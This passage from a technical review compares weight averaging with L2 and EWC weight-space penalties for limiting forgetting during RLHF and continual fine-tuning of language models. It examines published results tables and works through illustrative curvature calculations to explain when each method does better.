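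Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 for general use because it reduced the alignment tax in their experiments without lowering the reward. In all their averaging formulas, α multiplies the RLHF weights, so the recommendation, read literally, is a weighted average of 80% starting model and 20% RLHF model.

That is hard to reconcile with an undiminished reward. In the one-weight example, going 20% of the way to the new value gives a reward of 4.72, or 36% of the possible gain. Going 80% of the way gives 5.92, or 96% of the gain, while avoiding 36% of the forgetting. The description of α = 0.2 therefore fits a mix that is 80% RLHF model much better than one that is 20%.

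The experiments may have measured α from the opposite end. The reward may instead rise steeply near θ₀ and then level off, in which case the literal reading could be correct. The published text doesn't make clear which explanation is right, so a developer should test mixes near both ends before adopting the number.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

The biggest gap is that Lin and colleagues did not test EWC, although they mention it in their review of earlier work. They found that averaging beat penalties that use the same λ for every weight. A Fisher-weighted penalty such as EWC might have done better. EWC beat most other methods when Scholz and colleagues trained models to translate.

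The penalized models also never went through reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues first ran rejection sampling without a penalty until the reward levelled off. They collected the best-of-32 answers from that run, then fine-tuned the starting model on this fixed set with the penalty added. This was in effect the supervised fine-tuning of the previous section with better data, so λ set the trade-off between distance from the starting weights and the probability of the collected answers, not reward.

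Under the objective at the start of this section, the penalized model would write its own answers, so training could favour those that score well and require little movement from θ₀. With the fixed collection, the penalized model instead learns to imitate answers from models that had already moved away from θ₀ with no penalty to limit them. A penalty could therefore easily reduce reward more than it would in a real RLHF run.

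This procedure may also have put the penalties at a disadvantage. Early stopping used checkpoints from the original ten-round run, and averaging apparently used its final weights, but a penalized run approaches the model that imitates the collected answers as λ approaches zero. If imitation reaches a lower reward than the original run, the penalty curve will lie below the averaging curve even if the penalty is harmless. Averaging the unpenalized imitation model with θ₀ would have made the comparison fair.

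The grids of penalty strengths are narrow as well. The five L2 values span a factor of ten, and four of them lie between 0.04 and 0.1. By the one-weight formula, h/(h + λ), this grid suits a weight with curvature 0.05, which would move between 33% and 83% of the way to its best new value. A weight with curvature 4 would move at least 97% of the way at every setting, and one with curvature 0.001 would never move more than 9%. Both penalties reduced forgetting, but stronger or weaker values might have extended the curves. Averaging avoids this problem because α between 0 and 1 always covers the whole range.

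The exact objective is also uncertain. Lin and colleagues write it as the reward plus λ‖θ − θ₀‖, to be maximized, which would reward the model for moving away from its starting weights. The plus sign must be a misprint, because the penalties reduced both forgetting and reward, which only a minus sign would do. They also leave the L2 distance unsquared, although the L2-SP paper they cite squares it. Unlike a squared penalty, an unsquared one pulls with the same total force however far the model has moved, so a λ of 0.1 would have a quite different effect. Their released code should show which version they used.

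All the evidence against the penalties comes from one model with 3 billion weights, released in 2023, and one form of training. The experiments with PPO, DPO and the 7-billion-weight models tested averaging but not the L1 or L2 penalties.

### Fisher weighting across a series of preference tasks

The results for EWC come from work on continual preference learning, in which a model learns one set of human preferences after another. In *COPR*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-7B on three tasks in turn: giving helpful and harmless answers, summarizing Reddit posts, and completing film reviews in a positive tone. A separate automatic judge scored each task from 0 to 1.

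While the model learned to complete reviews, the penalty pulled it toward the weights it had reached after training on summaries, not toward the original instruction-tuned model. The scores therefore show how well the model kept earlier preferences, but don't measure the alignment tax on skills such as translation or reading comprehension.

Zhang and colleagues added the penalties to supervised fine-tuning on the answers people had preferred, rather than to a preference method, and these runs never used the rejected answers. Every baseline, with or without a weight-space penalty, also trained on 1% of the data from earlier tasks.

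The final average over the three tasks was 0.807 with L2, 0.813 with memory aware synapses (MAS) and 0.817 with EWC. DPO with the same replay scored 0.848. Scores on the first two tasks fell by 0.026 to 0.028 after the model learned them, and the drop was nearly the same for all three penalties and DPO. No run used replay alone, so the results don't show whether the penalties helped.

A later version, also titled *COPR* (2024), added plain fine-tuning on the three tasks, one after another. It also reported how much the score on each earlier task changed, on average, between the end of training on that task and the end of the whole series. Subtracting this change from the final score gives the model's score when it first learned the tasks, and hence how much the penalties lowered that score.

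| Method | First two tasks, when learned | First two tasks, at the end | Third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 0.815 | 0.772 | 0.580 |
| L2 | 0.796 | 0.772 | 0.640 |
| EWC | 0.795 | 0.782 | 0.645 |
| MAS | 0.796 | 0.782 | 0.639 |
| DPO with 5% replay | 0.826 | 0.802 | 0.672 |

With L2, forgetting dropped from 0.043 to 0.024, but only because the model learned about 0.02 less in the first place. It ended with the same score on the first two tasks as plain fine-tuning. When the penalty applied only from the second task onward, when there was an earlier preference task to protect, it lowered the score on that task by about 0.04.

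EWC and MAS reduced reward about as much as L2 did but retained more, finishing 0.01 higher on the first two tasks. In both versions of the experiment, EWC had the highest average over all tasks of the three penalties and L2 had the lowest. This is some evidence that knowing which weights matter helps in preference learning, though the advantage is no larger than the variation reported for individual task scores.

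On the third task, all three penalized runs scored about 0.06 higher than plain fine-tuning, even though a penalty should make the newest task harder to learn. Staying close to the previous weights may have prevented overfitting, as it seems to have done in the image experiments with L2-SP.

A misprint is also possible, because the three scores for plain fine-tuning average 0.708, but *COPR* gives their average as 0.720. If the third-task score is wrong, it should be 0.617, which would still be below the penalized runs. The L2 and EWC rows also have identical error ranges, to four decimal places, for all three tasks and both overall averages. At least one set is probably a copying error, so small differences between L2 and EWC mean little.

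DPO with replay did better than every penalized run, both when it learned the tasks and at the end. DPO also learned from the rejected answers, and the results table labels only DPO and the other preference methods as using replay in this version, so the comparison reflects the training data more than the penalties. Neither version includes a test of DPO with L2 or EWC added, which would have shown whether a penalty improves on DPO's own trade-off.

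Both versions introduce continual optimal policy regularization, which constrains the model's outputs. It stores some earlier prompts with their ranked answers and limits how far the relative probabilities of those answers can drift from target values. In the later version, it averaged 0.774 over the three tasks, compared with 0.758 for DPO with replay and 0.736 for EWC. Without the limits, its average dropped to 0.700.

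The published version of *COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) measures the drift as a squared difference in log-probabilities instead of KL divergence. KL divergence gives little weight to an answer to which the current model assigns low probability, even if people ranked it highly.

### A penalty on the reward model

The reward model can forget too, just as the policy (the language model that RLHF trains) can. If people's preferences change or the developer adds new subjects, the reward model needs further training, and a weight-space penalty can protect what it learned before.

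In *CPPO*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) tested this on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They trained a reward model with 1.3 billion weights on posts about relationships, then on posts from 28 other categories. The table shows how often the model gave the higher score to the summary people preferred.

| Reward model | Relationship posts (%) | Other posts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After the first task | 74.41 | – |
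| After both tasks, no penalty | 69.71 | 74.96 |
| After both tasks, with MAS | 72.03 | 74.82 |

MAS cut forgetting from 4.70 points to 2.38 and lowered the score on the new posts by 0.14 points. The test set for the new posts has about 38,000 comparisons, which gives a sampling error of roughly 0.2 points, so the true loss could be zero. This trade-off is much better than the penalties achieved in the COPR experiments, but the two tasks were very similar, since the model judged summaries of Reddit posts in both.

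To protect the policy itself, Zhang and colleagues used a penalty on outputs that compares the new and old models' log-probabilities for each generated answer. They strengthened the penalty for answers that were both likely and highly rewarded, to preserve good behaviour, and weakened it for likely answers with low rewards, so that the model could unlearn them.

L2 and EWC penalties resist changes to bad behaviour as much as changes to good behaviour. The Fisher values used in EWC measure how much each weight affects the model's outputs, but not whether people like those outputs. This may be one reason why weight-space penalties reduce reward in RLHF, where part of the aim is to remove behaviour the model already has.

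### Penalties inside the reinforcement learning loop

A fair test of the objective at the start of this section would add L2 or EWC to DPO or PPO, trace the trade-off curve, and compare it with averaging applied to the unpenalized run. No such comparison on a recent language model seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, either for these methods or for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is often used to train models on problems whose answers a program can check.

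GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer is correct, all the rewards equal the average and give no gradient, but a weight-space penalty would still pull the weights toward θ₀. On problems the model has mastered, the penalty would therefore keep pulling until the model began to make mistakes again and the reward gradient opposed it. In exchange for retention, the developer would accept some errors on problems that the model could otherwise solve every time.

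One way to lose less reward would be to weaken the penalty late in training. Another would be to run reinforcement learning without the penalty and average the weights afterwards.

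## Do later comparisons also favour averaging?

Most later studies favour averaging, but few test it against a weight-space penalty on a language model. More often, they compare one kind of averaging with another, or with replay. The studies that included L2 or EWC used small networks, image models or a single penalty strength.

### Averaging during training

Lin and colleagues averaged once, after RLHF had finished. Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Soup to Go*, average several times and let the model keep learning in between. They retitled the paper *Forget About It* in 2026 and added more carefully controlled experiments. Their method, sequential fine-tuning with averaging (SFA), works as follows:

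1. Train on the new task in the ordinary way for k steps.
2. Replace the current weights θ with βθ₀ + (1 − β)θ, where θ₀ is the model from before the new task.
3. Continue training from the mixed weights and merge again every k steps, with a last merge at the end of training.

Here β is the share of the old weights, so it equals 1 − α in the formula for model averaging. If SFA merges only once, at the end, it is ordinary model averaging, as in WiSE-FT, a 2022 method for image models. The reference θ₀ stays fixed during a task, and the merged model normally becomes the reference for the next task.

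Repeated merges compound, so four merges at β = 0.5 would leave only a sixteenth of a weight's displacement if the weight did not move between them. In most of the 2026 experiments, Kleiman and colleagues therefore choose β so that all the merges together would halve the displacement, which gives β = 0.159 for four merges. The model ends up farther from its starting weights than this because it keeps training between merges. If each quarter of training adds the same movement, four such merges leave the model at 66% of the distance that plain training would cover, compared with 50% for one final average.

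### From mathematics to law

In the main 2026 experiment, Qwen3-1.7B trained on mathematics problems and then on three legal tasks: choosing the right summary of a court's holding, spotting unfair clauses in terms of service, and recognizing sentences that overrule an earlier decision. The law stage took about 740 steps, and SFA merged every 185 steps. The table gives averages over three runs. GSM8K, the school mathematics test, measures retention.

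| Method | GSM8K (%) | Law (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics-trained start | 74.78 | 35.15 |
| Plain fine-tuning, learning rate 0.00001 | 67.07 | 91.30 |
| Plain fine-tuning, learning rate 0.000005 | 70.91 | 90.18 |
| One final average, α = 0.5 | 72.25 | 88.47 |
| SFA, four merges | 72.25 | 90.43 |
| Lookahead | 71.75 | 89.81 |

SFA, which merges weights periodically, scored 1.95 points higher on law than a single average at the end, with the same mathematics score. The gain had a standard deviation of 0.24 between runs. Lookahead, an older optimizer, did almost as well. It also merges periodically, but it replaces the reference with the merged weights each time.

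Plain fine-tuning at half the learning rate also came close to SFA. Over five runs, SFA led it by 0.65 points on mathematics and 0.11 on law, and both leads were smaller than their variation between runs. In the two runs that Kleiman and colleagues specified in advance, after fixing all the settings, plain fine-tuning was slightly ahead on both measures. The learning rate mattered even more when the same model learned four classification tasks in turn. SFA led plain fine-tuning by 10.3 points when both used the same learning rate, and by 1.1 when each used its best rate.

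The tuning in the law experiment was unusually even. SFA, Lookahead and plain fine-tuning each got three candidate settings. For each method, the chosen setting was the one with the best mathematics score on held-out questions, among those whose law score stayed within one point of a reference run. An earlier search on one run tried six mixing ratios for the single final average. But the experiment included neither an L2 penalty nor EWC, so it doesn't show how averaging compares with them.

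The experiment also measures only how well each method preserved one particular checkpoint. Qwen3-1.7B scored 79.9% on GSM8K before the mathematics stage, which lowered its score by about five points. Kleiman and colleagues also trained the original model directly on law, and plain fine-tuning cut its GSM8K score to 28.2%. In that test, averaging once at the end preserved the most mathematics performance of any method but reached only 87.5% on law, compared with 89.9% for SFA.

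Replay beat SFA when retention mattered most. The model scored 74.50% on GSM8K and about 89.7% on law when 500 stored mathematics problems supplied 1% of its input tokens. SFA with a stronger pull, set to remove three quarters of the displacement, scored 73.04% and 88.05%. The stored problems take about 0.4 MB, whereas SFA's copy of the old weights takes 6.88 GB. However, the 1% figure understates the amount of replay. Legal answers are short, so the mathematics solutions made up about 11% of the tokens the model learned to predict.

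### When one final average is enough

In single runs on older models, the gap between SFA and one final average was sometimes very large. After training on law, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 35% on GSM8K with SFA and 1% with one equal average at the end. The two methods' scores on each legal task differed by at most two points. Replaying mathematics data as 10% of training gave a higher GSM8K score than either, 51%.

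For Llama 2 7B, the scores were 46% with SFA and 0.15% with one final average. Part of that difference came from the SFA model learning less law. It got only 13% on the terms-of-service task, compared with 59% for the final average and 86% for plain fine-tuning. Scores of 13% and 87% recur across the models in this study and add up to 100%, which suggests that many models gave the same answer to every clause. Accuracy on this task is therefore a poor guide to how much law a model learned.

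The advantage disappeared when the two subjects were mathematics and code. Pythia-2.8B, trained on mathematics and then code, scored 33% on GSM8K and 6% on HumanEval, a programming test, whether it used one final average or SFA with two merges. Llama 2 7B was trained on code first, and one final average beat SFA with two merges on both tests, by 18% to 17% on HumanEval and 49% to 44% on GSM8K.

The amount of forgetting doesn't explain this pattern. Plain fine-tuning on either law or code reduced Pythia's GSM8K score from 38% to 1% or less. Averaging the final weights equally with the mathematics model's weights raised the score to 33% after code, but only to 4.8% after law.

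### L2 and EWC on handwritten digits

*Soup to Go* claims in its abstract that SFA outperforms L2 and EWC. The supporting experiment trained a small network to recognize the even digits and then the odd ones. Kleiman and colleagues varied λ for both penalties. For SFA, they varied first the mixing weight and then the number of steps between merges. L2 had a better trade-off curve than EWC, and selected SFA settings beat both.

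This is weak evidence about language models. The results appear only as curves on a graph, and the appendix has no matching L2 or EWC runs on a language model. SFA also had two adjustable settings while each penalty had one, so it had more chances to produce a good point. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the opposite ranking of the penalties on shuffled digits, so the ranking on small digit tasks evidently depends on the set-up.

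Another of their experiments comes closer to testing L2 on a language model, although they do not present it that way. They repeated the mathematics-to-law training with a merge after every update, which is the decoupled L2 penalty from earlier with β in place of ηλ. At the peak learning rate, their β corresponds to λ ≈ 94, within the range Feng and colleagues tried.

Merging at every step gave lower mathematics accuracy but higher law accuracy than merging four times, so neither schedule was better on both measures. The direction of this change is unsurprising because, under the same assumption of steady movement as before, merging at every step would leave the model at 72% of the plain distance, compared with 66% for four merges. On this evidence, a well-chosen decoupled L2 penalty may do about as well as periodic averaging, but the experiment used only one small model and did not trace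 a full curve for each schedule.

### Merging when the model has moved too far

Verma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, use distance to decide when to merge. They trained Gemma3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, to recommend products on Amazon. Each product has a code of four new tokens. The model takes the codes of the products a customer has already reviewed and predicts the next code.

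This task is so unlike ordinary text that plain fine-tuning destroyed the model's other skills. The model's average score on eight text benchmarks fell from 35.72 to about 15.5, roughly chance level, and almost all of the drop came in the first 2,000 steps. When the weights were averaged only once, at the end of training, no mixing ratio gave both language skills and good recommendations.

After every update, ORBIT calculates the share of weights whose sign differs from their starting sign. If the share exceeds a limit, ORBIT moves each weight to the midpoint between its current and starting values. The main experiments used limits of 0.70% and 0.75%. The comparison included SFA, which also used midpoints, and an L2 penalty toward the instruction-tuned weights.

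In the table, the first number in each cell is the text average. The second is the percentage of customers for whom the correct next product was among the model's top ten recommendations.

| Method | Sports | Toys | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.72 / 0 | 35.72 / 0 | 35.72 / 0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 15.52 / 3.76 | 15.59 / 6.57 | 15.69 / 6.06 |
| L2, λ = 0.0001 | 15.76 / 3.53 | 15.66 / 6.09 | 15.75 / 5.49 |
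| SFA, every 2,000 steps | 30.27 / 2.15 | 28.55 / 4.36 | 26.44 / 3.64 |
| ORBIT, limit 0.75% | 28.95 / 2.58 | 30.86 / 4.55 | 25.33 / 4.37 |
| ORBIT, limit 0.70% | 28.88 / 2.42 | 30.98 / 4.40 | 30.47 / 3.90 |

The L2 penalty lowered recommendation scores by 6% to 9% and preserved almost none of the text skills. Both kinds of repeated averaging preserved much more of those skills but lowered recommendation scores by a quarter to almost half.

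The two methods were not tuned equally in this comparison, which otherwise looks like the clearest case of a weight-space penalty doing worse than averaging on a language model. The table has only one value of λ. The averaging runs used a constant learning rate of 0.001 for up to 200,000 steps. The L2 run apparently followed the basic recipe, in which the learning rate peaked at 0.02 and training lasted 50,000 steps. Some of the retention credited to averaging may therefore come from its learning rate, which was 20 times lower than that peak. The comparison does not include a plain run at 0.001, which would have shown how much.

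The penalty may also have been far too weak. If it was decoupled, it would have undone only about 4% of a weight's displacement over the whole run, assuming nothing else moved that weight, whereas one merge undoes 50%. If the penalty was part of the loss instead, the optimizer would have rescaled it, and its effective strength is harder to estimate. Either way, the text score is so close to that of plain fine-tuning that we would need to test larger penalties before concluding that L2 can't help.

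Verma and colleagues left out EWC because they assumed no access to the original training data, but Scholz and colleagues got good results with public instruction data instead.

The two averaging methods differ modestly. On sports products, SFA preserved more text ability and ORBIT made better recommendations. ORBIT merged often at first and then about once every 3,000 steps, so late in training it behaved much like SFA with a fixed interval. On the larger Gemma3-4B, the two nearly tied, with ORBIT scoring 47.94 on text and 2.58 on recommendations and SFA scoring 48.12 and 2.54.

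ORBIT's limit needs tuning, as λ does. When Verma and colleagues measured ordinary squared-root distance instead of sign changes, a limit of 50 preserved nearly all the text skill (35.66) but cut the sports recommendation score to 1.26. A limit of 500 raised that score to 2.58 but preserved almost no text skill.

### EWC against averaging in image models

Marouf, Roy and colleagues compared averaging with EWC on image classification in *Weighted Ensemble Models Are Strong Continual Learners* (2023). They split each dataset into ten tasks and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on them in order. After each task, they mixed the new weights with the averaged weights from the previous task, using α = 0.4, and started the next task from the result.

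The table shows accuracy on all classes after the last task. Marouf and colleagues added their averaging to SLCA, an earlier method that trains the pretrained layers slowly and then readjusts the classifier for all classes seen so far.

| Dataset | Plain | EWC | SLCA | SLCA with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (birds) | 68.07 | 68.32 | 84.71 | 85.95 |
| Cars-196 | 49.74 | 52.50 | 67.73 | 73.35 |
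| CIFAR-100 | 88.86 | 89.30 | 91.53 | 92.00 |
| ImageNet-R | 71.80 | 70.27 | 77.00 | 77.47 |

On birds, averaging scored 17.6 points higher than EWC, but nearly all of that gap came from SLCA, the method it was added to. A fairer comparison measures each method against the same training without it. Across the four datasets, EWC changed the accuracy of plain fine-tuning by 0.25, 2.76, 0.44 and −1.53 points, while averaging added 1.24, 5.62, 0.47 and 0.47 points to SLCA. Averaging gained more on every dataset, even though SLCA had left less room for improvement, but the two gains were almost the same on CIFAR-100. EWC's scores on birds and cars also varied by about three points between runs, and Marouf and colleagues do not describe a search over its λ.

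They then used the Fisher information from EWC to give each weight its own mixing ratio. The ratio favours the old value if the weight had high Fisher information on the previous task, and the new value if it has high Fisher information on the current one. This raised accuracy by a further 0.8 to 3.6 points. Fisher information thus helped more in averaging than it had as part of a penalty in the same experiments.

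Averaging did badly when the models had little in common. Marouf and colleagues also trained a separate model on each task from the same pretrained network and averaged them all. Accuracy on cars was 36.20%, compared with 49.74% from plain training on one task after another, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 61.68%, compared with 88.86%. Averaging also worked poorly for networks trained from scratch. Their explanation is that models trained separately can end up so far apart that their average is no good for any task.

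### Combining averaging with a penalty

A developer can also combine averaging with a penalty. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2022), in *Weight Averaging*, tried this on speech recognition, with a penalty on outputs instead of weights. The penalty, called learning without forgetting, keeps the model's outputs on the new recordings close to those of the previous model. It had done best among the penalty-type methods in earlier work on speech recognition.

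The model had 46.8 million weights and was trained on English, Dutch, Swedish, Polish and Russian in turn. Only the weights shared by all languages were averaged, and each language counted equally in the final average. The table gives the percentage of words the model got wrong, so lower is better.

| Method | English | Russian | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 59.4 | 11.0 | 34.73 |
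| Output penalty | 54.4 | 10.0 | 32.93 |
| Averaging | 21.2 | 15.5 | 20.28 |
| Both | 20.4 | 14.8 | 19.54 |

Averaging did far more than the penalty to preserve English, the first language, but it made Russian, the last one, noticeably worse. Adding the penalty to averaging improved results in both languages. On six dialects of English, where there was much less forgetting, adding the penalty to an equal average did not help. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme did not test L2 or EWC, and neither Kleiman and colleagues nor Verma and colleagues averaged a model trained with one of those penalties. The combination is easy to try, because a developer who trains with a weight-space penalty already has the starting weights in memory.

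## Why might averaging beat a penalty?

A penalty and an average can leave a model equally far from its starting weights but divide that distance differently among the weights. Which division is better depends on how steeply the loss on the old skills and the loss on the new task rise.

### Two curvatures

The earlier one-weight formula, h/(h + λ), covered only the new task. To compare the methods we also need a loss for the old skills. Suppose this loss is lowest at the starting weights θ₀, and the new task's loss is lowest at θ*, the weights that unpenalized training would eventually reach:

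old loss = ½ Σ gᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

new loss = ½ Σ hᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Each weight has one curvature for the old skills, gᵢ, and another for the new task, hᵢ. The calculations that follow are an illustration, not a published result.

The best trade-offs minimize the new loss plus μ times the old loss, where μ sets how much the old skills count. For each weight, the slopes of these two terms cancel at one point between θ₀ᵢ and θ*ᵢ. The table compares that point with the value each method produces.

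| Method | Fraction of the way weight i moves | Gives the best trade-off when |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | hᵢ/(hᵢ + μgᵢ) | always |
| EWC | hᵢ/(hᵢ + λFᵢ) | F is proportional to g |
| L2 | hᵢ/(hᵢ + λ) | g is the same for every weight |
| Averaging | α | h is proportional to g |

Averaging is ideal if each weight's importance to the new task is proportional to its importance to the old skills. The benefit and harm of moving a weight then rise together, so there is no reason to favour one weight over another.

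In a two-weight example, both weights start at 0, and the new loss is lowest when both equal 1. The new-task curvatures are h = (10, 1). The new loss is 5.5 before training, and averaging with α = 0.5 reduces it to 1.375. The table shows the new loss under each penalty when λ is set to give the same old loss as averaging.

| Old-skill curvatures g | Old loss | New loss: averaging | L2 | EWC with F = g |
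|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 1.375 | 1.375 | 1.54 | 1.375 |
| (1, 1) | 0.25 | 1.375 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| (1, 10) | 1.375 | 1.375 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

In the first row, L2 moves the first weight 52% of the way and the second only 10%, although moving the second would do the old skills little harm. In the second row, both weights matter equally to the old skills, so moving the first one further, as L2 does, works better. In the last row, the two tasks depend on different weights, and averaging does far worse than either penalty.

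EWC matches or beats the other two methods in every row, but only because its Fisher values are exact. If they were swapped in the first row, its new loss would be 1.62, worse than L2's.

EWC can also do worse than averaging when weights interact. Suppose there are two weights and both losses have the same matrix of second derivatives, with 5.5 on the diagonal and 4.5 off it. The curvature is then 10 when the weights move together and 1 when they move by equal amounts in opposite directions. EWC keeps only the two diagonal values, which are equal, so it becomes an L2 penalty. If the best new weights lie one unit away in each of those two directions, the results are the same as in the first row, 1.375 for averaging and 1.54 for EWC. Averaging needs no estimate of either matrix, and it is ideal whenever the two are proportional.

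Similar curvatures are plausible in a language model because some of a layer's inputs are large for almost any text, and the weights that multiply them affect almost any output. But Lin and colleagues did not measure either curvature in their RLHF experiments, so we don't know whether OpenLLaMA-3B resembled the first row or the last. A developer could check by estimating Fisher values on text that exercises the old skills and again on the alignment data, then comparing them.

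Training runs also rarely reach θ*. A short run of gradient descent already acts like a mild L2 penalty, and averaging then shrinks every movement by the same factor. Adam evens out the step sizes, so a short run with Adam acts less like an L2 penalty.

### Do old skills fade quadratically?

If the old loss is quadratic, averaging with ratio α leaves α² of the forgetting. Results from Kleiman and colleagues allow a rough check, because they tried several mixing ratios on Pythia-2.8B after it had learned mathematics and then law or code. The last two columns give the drop in GSM8K accuracy as a share of the drop under plain fine-tuning.

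| Share of new weights, α | Predicted, α² | After law | After code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 29% | – |
| 0.3 | 9% | – | 0% |
| 0.4 | 16% | – | 11% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 87% | 14% |
| 0.7 | 49% | – | 43% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 100% | – |

After training on code, averaging recovered somewhat more mathematics accuracy than the quadratic approximation predicts, but after training on law it recovered far less. Each result comes from a single run and measures accuracy, not loss. One wrong step can spoil a long solution, so accuracy may fall sharply while the loss rises only moderately. Still, the approximation clearly fits some pairs of tasks better than others.

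### More diverse features

Lin and colleagues argue instead that the models from before and after RLHF rely on partly different features of the input, and that averaging the models combines those features.

The theory describes a one-layer classifier. The input consists of many separate features, and each of two models selects n of them and fits a linear classifier to their sum. Each feature fails with probability p, in which case it points to a class chosen at random. The averaged model uses the mean of the two selections and the mean of the two classifiers.

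If both models classify inputs into the same classes and share s of their features, a single model has accuracy F((1 − p)√n), and the averaged model has accuracy

F(√2(1 − p)n/√(n + s))

where F is a function that rises with its argument. With two classes, ten features per model and p = 0.7, a single model is right 84% of the time. The averaged model is right 92% of the time if the models share no features, 87% if they share five and 84% if they share all ten. With no overlap, it does as well as one model with twenty features, because so many weak features seldom fail together.

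If the two tasks have no classes in common, averaging leaves the accuracy on both unchanged. Proposition 5.1 gives the difference between these two cases:

F(√2(1 − p)n/√(n + s)) − F((1 − p)√n) ≥ 0

The difference is zero when s = n, so averaging helps most when the tasks are similar and the models solve them in different ways.

However, the proposition compares averaging on similar tasks with averaging on unrelated ones, not averaging with a penalty. In the proposition, averaging never lowers accuracy on either task, whereas in the RLHF experiments it generally lowered the reward as it restored old skills. The formula covers only equal mixing, and the proof assumes little noise and orthogonal features, meaning that none carries information about another.

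Another difficulty is that the two models probably share most of their features, because RLHF starts at θ₀ and usually changes the weights only slightly. The formula predicts almost no gain in that case.

### The evidence from averaging layers

Support from language models comes from an experiment in which Lin and colleagues averaged one part of the network at a time. They reasoned that chat and benchmark tasks are most alike in the lowest layers, where better representations of words help with both, so under the theory, averaging those layers should give the largest gains. Averaging layers 1–8 of OpenLLaMA-3B raised both the reward and the benchmark scores, and Zephyr-7B-β showed a similar pattern when an open preference model judged its answers.

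The two-loss calculation can't explain this. If training had reached the lowest new loss, moving any group of weights partway back would raise it. So RLHF had either stopped short of the best weights for those layers or gone past them.

Diverse features could explain the gain, but so could reduced overfitting. Suppose a weight starts at 0.20, its best value for unseen prompts is 0.25, and noise in the training data moves it to 0.30. Averaging the starting and final values with α = 0.5 gives 0.25. *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) analyzes this idea mathematically. In its analysis, a model fine-tuned without regularization fits the noise in its training data, which adds error on both the new task and the old one. The paper reports that combining the pretrained and fine-tuned models worked well on both tasks, but it also finds that a suitable penalty improves both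 the new-task loss and the combined loss. Overfitting is therefore a reason to keep weights near their starting values, but it is not evidence that averaging does this better than a penalty.

A developer could distinguish between these explanations by repeating RLHF with an L2 penalty on only the first eight layers. If the reward rose as much as it did with averaging, averaging's advantage could be explained without assuming that it pools the features of two models.

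In a follow-up test, Lin and colleagues compared a uniform ratio with ratios that were 0.1 lower in the output layers, or in both the middle and output layers, and found that some unequal ratios did better. In their formula α multiplies the RLHF weights, so these settings keep more of RLHF's changes in the input layers than in the output layers, which is the opposite of what the first experiment suggests. The two results would agree if α actually measured the share of the starting model, a possibility that their recommendation of α = 0.2 had already raised.

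### Cheaper search

Averaging also has a practical advantage that doesn't depend on any theory, because one training run supplies every value of α.

Suppose training takes 20 hours and testing takes one. In 105 hours a developer can train and test five penalized models, or train one unpenalized model and test 85 mixtures of it with θ₀.

A finer sweep leaves fewer gaps in the trade-off curve, so the developer is more likely to find the reward and retention they want. But benchmark scores contain random error, so choosing the best of many mixtures tends to pick some that scored well by luck, which inflates the results of the method with more attempts.

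But a coarse grid of λ values can't by itself explain why the penalized OpenLLaMA models did worse. Testing more values would add points to the graph, but any penalized model already below the averaging curve would stay there.

The penalty's results might change with better tuning of the other settings. An L2 penalty adds λ to the curvature along every weight. For plain gradient descent, this reduces the largest stable learning rate from 2/h to 2/(h + λ), where h is the largest curvature of the unpenalized loss. With h = 4 and λ = 12, the limit falls from 0.5 to 0.125. A strong penalty may therefore need a lower learning rate and a longer run. With averaging, the developer tunes one unpenalized run, which benefits every mixture of its weights with the starting weights.

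Averaging repeatedly during training loses most of this advantage, since each merging interval and each ratio requires a new run. A developer can also get the advantage with a penalty, by training once with a weak one and then averaging the result with θ₀ at many ratios, which gives a whole curve from a single run.

### When the pull acts

A merge is itself the solution of a penalized problem. In *Forget About It*, Kleiman and colleagues show that mixing trained weights z with an anchor a gives

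(1 − β)z + βa = the x that minimizes ½‖x − z‖² + [β/(2(1 − β))]‖x − a‖²

The first term penalizes distance from the trained weights, and the second penalizes distance from the anchor. Equal mixing (β = 0.5) corresponds to a penalty strength of 1, and keeping a fifth of the movement (β = 0.8) corresponds to a strength of 4.

This is the L2 objective with ½‖x − z‖² in place of the new task's loss. That term rises at the same rate in every direction away from z. An L2 penalty acts during training, so the new task's gradient can counteract the pull toward the starting weights where the task's loss is steep. A single merge happens after training has finished, so no gradient counteracts its pull.

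Kleiman and colleagues prove that, under plain gradient descent, merging after every step is identical to an L2 penalty if β = ηλ and the learning rate rises from η to η/(1 − ηλ). For η = 0.01 and λ = 4, the learning rate becomes 0.0104.

Other schedules fall between L2 and a single average. Take two weights with curvatures 10 and 1, a learning rate of 0.01 and β = 0.5. If training continues until the cycle of steps and merges settles down, the weights have covered these fractions of the distance to θ* just after each merge:

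| Steps between merges | h = 10 | h = 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 1.1 |

With a merge at every step, the first weight moves about nine times as far as the second, as it would under a strong L2 penalty. With 200 steps between merges, both weights have time to approach θ* before each merge halves their displacement, so they move almost equally, as in averaging. The timing of the pull therefore controls how much the new task's curvature shapes the result. Whether that influence helps depends again on the old skills' curvature.

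Kleiman and colleagues found that neither merging at every step nor merging four times was clearly better, so timing alone is unlikely to explain a large advantage for averaging over a penalty.

EWC fits the same scheme. With λ = 1, applying the penalty as a separate step after each update moves weight i back by the fraction ηFᵢ of its displacement, which is in effect a merge where every weight has its own mixing ratio. Kleiman and colleagues point out that the result differs slightly from ordinary EWC training, which calculates both gradients before moving any weights.

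### Averaging with Fisher information

Giving each weight its own ratio also works after training. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, treat each model as a Gaussian estimate of the best weights and look for the weights that are most probable under all the estimates together. If every weight is equally certain, the answer is a plain average. If its Fisher information measures how certain each weight is, the answer for two models is

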